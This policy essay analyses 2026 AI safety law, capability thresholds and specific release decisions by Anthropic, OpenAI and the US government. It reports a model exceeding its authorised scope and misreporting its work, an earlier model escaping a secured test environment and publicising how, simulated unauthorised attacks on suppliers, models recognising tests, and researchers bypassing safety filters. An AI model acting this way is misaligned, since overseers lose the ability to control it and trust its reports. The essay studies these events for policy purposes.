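California's Senate Bill 53 defines the catastrophe that developers must consider as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its full duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer decides which capabilities could lead to such an incident, sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and must follow the framework it publishes. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company of this size. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must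 publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can lawfully relax a threshold as long as it explains why.

New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a standard rather than a rule, so developers would have had to guess what a court would call unreasonable. But it would have let someone other than the developer decide whether a risk was acceptable. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California in requiring developers to publish and follow their own frameworks.

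Companies may also promise less if their published promises become enforceable. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety rules, criticised it as weaker than the company's main policy, with no binding provisions on models used internally. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both this document and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. A company has good reason not to make every experimental safety goal a legal duty, but as a result California enforces the less demanding document and the main policy remains voluntary.

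### Amodei's proposal for regulators

In 2026 Anthropic itself asked for governments to have the power to stop releases, though it changed its mind about how much evidence they should need. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". By October the company was circulating a draft bill in Washington that would let the government block a release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

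The draft's harm condition closely resembled California's, but the word "imminently" made the knowledge condition much harder to meet. Tests might show that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon when nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. The model would then have crossed a capability threshold, but a court might well find that no attack was imminent. Calvin complained that the draft set an "enormously high bar" for government action and would also have overridden significant parts of state law.

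Amodei (2026) outlined a broader scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted AI development to slow down enough for companies to manage it safely. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the whole frontier.

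Several of these proposals would transfer decisions from the developer to the state. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, public agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. The law would also forbid companies to train or deploy a model that crosses a specified capability threshold unless safety and security improved to match. This would give regulators grounds to act even when no attack is imminent. Amodei argued that voluntary promises cannot be enough when one company's failure could endanger the public.

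Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down. Parekh says the combination would amount to something like a licence to train. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret.

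The speed limit needs less judgement about danger. For 60 to 90 days, a new model with significantly greater capabilities could not contribute to research on improving later models. Someone would have to decide what counts as significantly greater, without having to prove what harm the model might do. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version that exempts work on safety and security.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported risk assessments but asked who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He doubted that anyone could specify a report that a determined company could not game, and cited Anthropic's two frameworks as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and another for themselves. An agency with the power to reject a developer's threshold would help only if it had enough expertise and access to know when to reject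 one.

Other critics oppose thresholds that companies can pass by adding safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Under their proposal, legislators would decide whether to ban such AI, but someone would still have to define the level at which control fails.

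### Altman and Brockman's shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that all developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The main requirement for the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

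Common limits would partly solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning the pause, because a company that stopped at the limit would not fall behind if its rivals stopped there too. But the Greek outlet Infocom notes that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

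The most important detail is how to measure capability. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in an earlier OpenAI post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The tester takes a text the model has not trained on and records the probability p that the model gave to each token before seeing it. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p, so a lower score is better.

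GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (e⁻⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37). A more recent model, which scored about 0.76 (47%), began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit for this score and on what they must achieve before going beyond it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he proposed no figure or date for the first limit.

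Perplexity has an advantage over the tests developers use now because it keeps falling even as models reach the top of those tests. It also reflects progress from more efficient algorithms better than a compute threshold does. But a threshold based on perplexity would have no harm condition. A developer that stopped at 0.70 would be taking a precaution against something dangerous that might appear beyond that point, without being able to name the danger or estimate its probability.

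The number is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two companies' models assign the same probability to a text, with a total −log p of 1,140. If the first company's software divides the text into 1,500 tokens, its model scores 0.76 per token. If the second company's software divides it into 1,200, its model scores 0.95. With a limit of 0.80, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue, although their models predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

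It would not remove the difference between datasets, which OpenAI acknowledges. Code may be easier to predict than a novel, and a model will do better on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders don't have, and Infocom relays a report that nobody outside the company can verify them. Developers would need a common set of texts that none of them had trained on, and a trusted body would have to keep them secret and run the test.

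Even then, a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable by putting more of its effort into training them to reason step by step. Such training greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity, as Pachocki concedes. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations, which brings back the disputes about what those evaluations prove.

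### Whether the dispute improves when it moves to drafting

Arguing about a threshold when a company writes it is better than arguing about a finished model, but much of the benefit depends on the argument happening before the company has a model near the threshold. Anthropic wrote its first weapons thresholds well before it had a model that might cross them. But when Anthropic changed its research threshold in 2026, and when OpenAI rewrote its framework, the companies already had models near the thresholds. People drafting the text at that point know which product it will delay, as OpenAI's staff did when they decided about releasing GPT-2.

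The dispute has become more public. In 2019 critics had no text from OpenAI to compare with its decision. Now anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, as Williams and Freund did to show that Anthropic had reversed its starting point on safeguards. But companies do not always explain a change, and the public may see only a summary of the full frameworks that the EU's AI Office receives.

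It is less clear that more people can take part in setting thresholds. Hundreds of organisations and experts contributed to the European Code, and elected legislators chose California's limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Within those limits, the developer alone still decides which abilities are dangerous and how strong they must be. Future victims and competitors' customers have no vote on its thresholds. Amodei's agency would at least have to answer to the public through courts and legislators.

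Technical definitions can exclude people too. A voter can have an opinion on whether 50 deaths is too many, but very few voters can judge whether a log-perplexity limit should be 0.70 or 0.75, or notice that a new dataset has shifted every score. The choice of limit could matter more than the number of deaths in the statute. A regulator could make each technical limit easier to debate by publishing examples of what models on either side of it can do and stating how much risk the regulator is prepared to accept.

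Lawmakers could also restrict when a developer may loosen its own rules. Under the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to change their pay, but the change takes effect only after the next election. A similar rule for AI companies would apply a weaker threshold only to models whose training had not yet begun, so developers could not relax a threshold for a model already waiting for release. They could still correct mistakes and tighten a threshold immediately.

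## Release decisions made where no threshold applied

A capability threshold applies only to the danger it names. The argument that thresholds could replace precaution assumed that every way a model could lead to severe harm depends on an ability for which the developer has set a threshold. Four decisions in 2026, none of them required by a capability threshold, cast doubt on that assumption. Anthropic kept a model from the public in April, the US government forced it to withdraw another in June, OpenAI cancelled a release in September, and Anthropic postponed training its next model in November.

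### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but chose not to release it to the public. Anthropic feared that attackers would use such a model to break into computers, and it wanted defenders to find and repair software flaws first. It gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations also got access.

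Anthropic's evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's had been for GPT-2. Without human help, Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. When Anthropic tested its models on flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

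Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public was not the result of a capability threshold, and its Responsible Scaling Policy would have allowed the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the model for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, for misalignment (aims or behaviour its developer did not intend) and for the automation of research. It judged the catastrophic risk low in every area, and it expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It covered hacking in a separate part of the card.

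The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to publish one when it was due. If so, Anthropic did not meet its policy's reporting requirement, even though it was stricter about releasing the model than the policy required.

OpenAI already had thresholds for hacking, and Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview comes close to meeting the higher one, Critical. Under OpenAI's thresholds, Anthropic might have been required to take steps similar to those it took voluntarily.

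The missing threshold also made it harder to answer the charge that the warning was marketing. That charge predates Mythos. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. But Anthropic could profit even from a sincere warning. Mint pointed out that the company had built and tested Mythos itself and stood to gain if people thought the model was far ahead of its rivals. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay five times the price of Opus.

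Mint still took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a competitor of Anthropic, had joined the scheme. Maintainers of open-source software had also noticed a sudden improvement in bug reports produced with AI, according to The Decoder. Their experience supports the claim that AI had become good at finding flaws, though it doesn't show that limited access was the right response. If Anthropic had published a hacking threshold a year earlier, critics could have compared the test results with it and would have found it harder to argue that the company's discovery of the danger was conveniently timed for the launch.

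### Claude Fable 5

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with strong filters against hacking requests. It released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

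Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found one way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw.

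Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the marginal risk of the bypass was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but it also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

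The fear in this case was familiar, but nobody had written down how weak a safeguard may be before a government should withdraw the model it protects. Even good safeguards sometimes fail, and Anthropic argued that every company's protections have narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled each model with such a weakness would halt nearly all new releases. Sunstein made the same objection to precautionary rules that set no minimum for how serious a risk must be.

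A defender of the directive could reply that the Amazon finding mattered as a warning. If researchers got past the filters within three days, someone might soon get further, and a short suspension gave the government time to find out whether that was possible. This is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it would apply to any strong hacking model that depends on filters, and by Anthropic's account the government did not make it in its letter.

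Anthropic responded by asking for a shared scale of severity, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a common scoring system together with a shared playbook for responding. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
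- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can learn of it

Anthropic's outline did not specify how to combine the four scores, and adding them could mislead. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A bypass that gives no new ability but is easy to use and widely known might score 0, 1, 3 and 3. One that gives a powerful new ability but takes skill and is little known might score 3, 2, 1 and 1. Both total 7, although only the second could help an attacker. Setting the total to 0 whenever new ability scores 0 would avoid this.

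The proposal also did not include a score at which a government should recall a model, although Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately against the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. Still, if the two sides in June had agreed on a scale, they could have argued about a specific score.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

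Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also sometimes misreported what it had done, and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. These behaviors don't show that the model had acquired a new dangerous ability, since weak and very strong models alike can exceed their instructions or keep to them. The hacking threshold could not have separated the two release decisions either, because OpenAI had already placed the earlier GPT-6 Astra at Critical and released it.

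Jain did not say in the statement where the bar was. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for whether a model keeps to its instructions. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its safety overview named a threshold for hacking but only compared Astra's conduct with that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The overview did not give a number of flags that would have stopped the release.

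The bar may be that a new model must not behave worse than the last one. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on scope and on reporting its actions. But such a bar depends on how the previous model behaved. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol received 100 flags, GPT-6 Astra 50 and GPT-6.1 Astra 70. GPT-6.1 Astra would then fail, even though it behaved better than Sol, which OpenAI had been willing to release.

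A comparison between models also depends on the test. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. OpenAI's finding that Astra is better at staying within its limits can still be true, since the two organisations gave the model different tasks. But a company could pass or fail the same model by choosing between the two sets of tasks.

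A fixed limit would have its own difficulties. If a model misbehaved in none of 54,000 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of misbehaviour would still be about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a model doing a million real tasks a day could fail up to 55 times a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise tests.

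Someone also has to decide how much usefulness to sacrifice. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that stopped to ask permission at every obstacle would rarely exceed its authority, but few people would want to use it. Setting a limit on unauthorised actions is therefore partly a value judgement, like deciding how much risk a weapons threshold should allow.

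### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November mainly concerned development. The company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so it had no finished model to release or withhold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had separately paused the general release of new advanced models.

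Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. His reason, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, was to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He feared that model weights might be stolen and that models might not share human values. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but this evidence was general, as Amodei considered the number typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Mathur reports that the company used the time to build restricted computing clusters and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

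Some of this work matches the plans that Anthropic's policy lists for a company that has met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic had met it three weeks earlier, but that did not oblige the company to postpone training. Amodei put the gap between leading American companies at a few months, so a six-week delay was a considerable sacrifice.

A precautionary decision doesn't need an incident to justify it, so the lack of one doesn't count against the decision. But Anthropic gave no test for the higher standard, so outsiders can't tell in January whether the company has met it or has only waited as long as it could.

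### Ability, conduct and unlisted risks

These cases show that a standard of conduct, as well as a capability threshold, can stop a release. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, and a single working exploit may be enough to show the ability. A standard of conduct concerns what the model does, and how often, when it could do otherwise. Evidence of good conduct has to come from many ordinary tasks, because one success or failure reveals little about how often the model behaves well.

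Dangerous abilities and misleading behaviour also need different remedies. Filters and restricted access can make a dangerous ability harder to misuse, but they don't stop a model from misleading an authorised customer about the work it has done. To deal with that, the developer has to retrain the model, monitor it or withhold it.

Capability still affects how well a model must behave. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained, yet warned that its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because the model was so capable. An earlier version had escaped from a secured test environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000 and causes $100 of damage each time, while a more capable one misbehaves in 1 task in 10,000 and causes $10,000. The expected damage is $0.10 a task for the first model and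 $1 for the second, so a standard that considered only how often models misbehave would favour the one expected to do ten times as much damage.

When a risk is unlisted, the decision-maker identifies the danger, weighs the evidence and chooses the remedy at the time of the decision, with no named ability or required rate of good behaviour to apply. Anthropic made this kind of judgement about Mythos Preview, and the US government made one about Fable 5 when it decided how serious one weakness was. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra falls between applying a standard and making a judgement, because Jain referred to a bar but did not say what it was.

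### Whether a longer list would have been enough

The cases of 2026 partly support the view that the lists were still new and that developers can extend them. All four decisions concerned dangers that people had already foreseen. OpenAI had tracked hacking since 2023, and Karnofsky had written about people breaking through safeguards in 2024. By December 2026 DeepSeek had a policy that covered a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The companies and the government knew about these dangers but had no written limits for them. Anthropic could copy a hacking threshold from OpenAI, and OpenAI could publish its standard for conduct.

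OpenAI has begun to move in that direction, since passing the first of its proposed shared thresholds would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule that allowed no decline in monitorability would have blocked a model the company chose to release. OpenAI also conceded that interpreting shared standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

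Developers can also remove risks from their lists, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher defended it and added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. If that is right, some well-known dangers will stay off the list because developers have no good test on which to base a threshold.

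The argument that any list of abilities will be incomplete is mainly logical. A developer can test whether a model has each ability on the list, but no test can show that the list includes everything that matters. Adding an entry for "any other severe risk" would complete the list, but that entry would name no ability or level of evidence, so anyone who applied it would be using the precautionary principle again. The ban on "unreasonable" risk in the first version of New York's RAISE Act was a clause of this type.

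The logical point is sound, but it doesn't show how often developers will need such a clause. If they add a threshold after each surprise, they can handle later cases of the same kind routinely and will need judgement only for dangers that are new or hard to measure. Those may be few, but the first model with a new ability may do the most damage because nobody has prepared for it.

### The cost of discretion

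Decisions without a written limit are hard to predict and contest, which was the original complaint against precaution. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without notice on a Friday evening. The company could test the Amazon finding, but it had no published standard for showing that it was too minor to justify a recall. Other developers could not tell whether the same weakness in their own models would lead to a similar order.

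Leaving release decisions to a company's discretion causes similar problems. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, so it decided which companies could repair their software first. An excluded small software firm could not appeal by showing that it met some stated condition. AI companies also have to guess what their rivals will do. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and that its pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

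Companies can just as easily use their discretion to release a model. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, critics could have called the decision reckless but could not have shown that it broke a promise. OpenAI could have decided that GPT-6.1 Astra's better persistence made up for its worse conduct. The companies that made cautious decisions in 2026 might decide differently under more commercial pressure.

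Such judgements would be easier to contest, even without a complete list, if the decision-maker had to publish its reasons and evidence and review the decision by a fixed date. The European Commission's procedure of 2000 already included revision and consistency between similar cases. If Anthropic is right that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, the order against Fable 5 was inconsistent, because it covered only two models. Anthropic did better with Mythos Preview, because it published test results that outsiders could examine and explained what it feared. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it asked for government involvement in releases to follow a "durable, transparent process". The same demand could apply to a developer that withholds a model or releases one under an unpublished standard.
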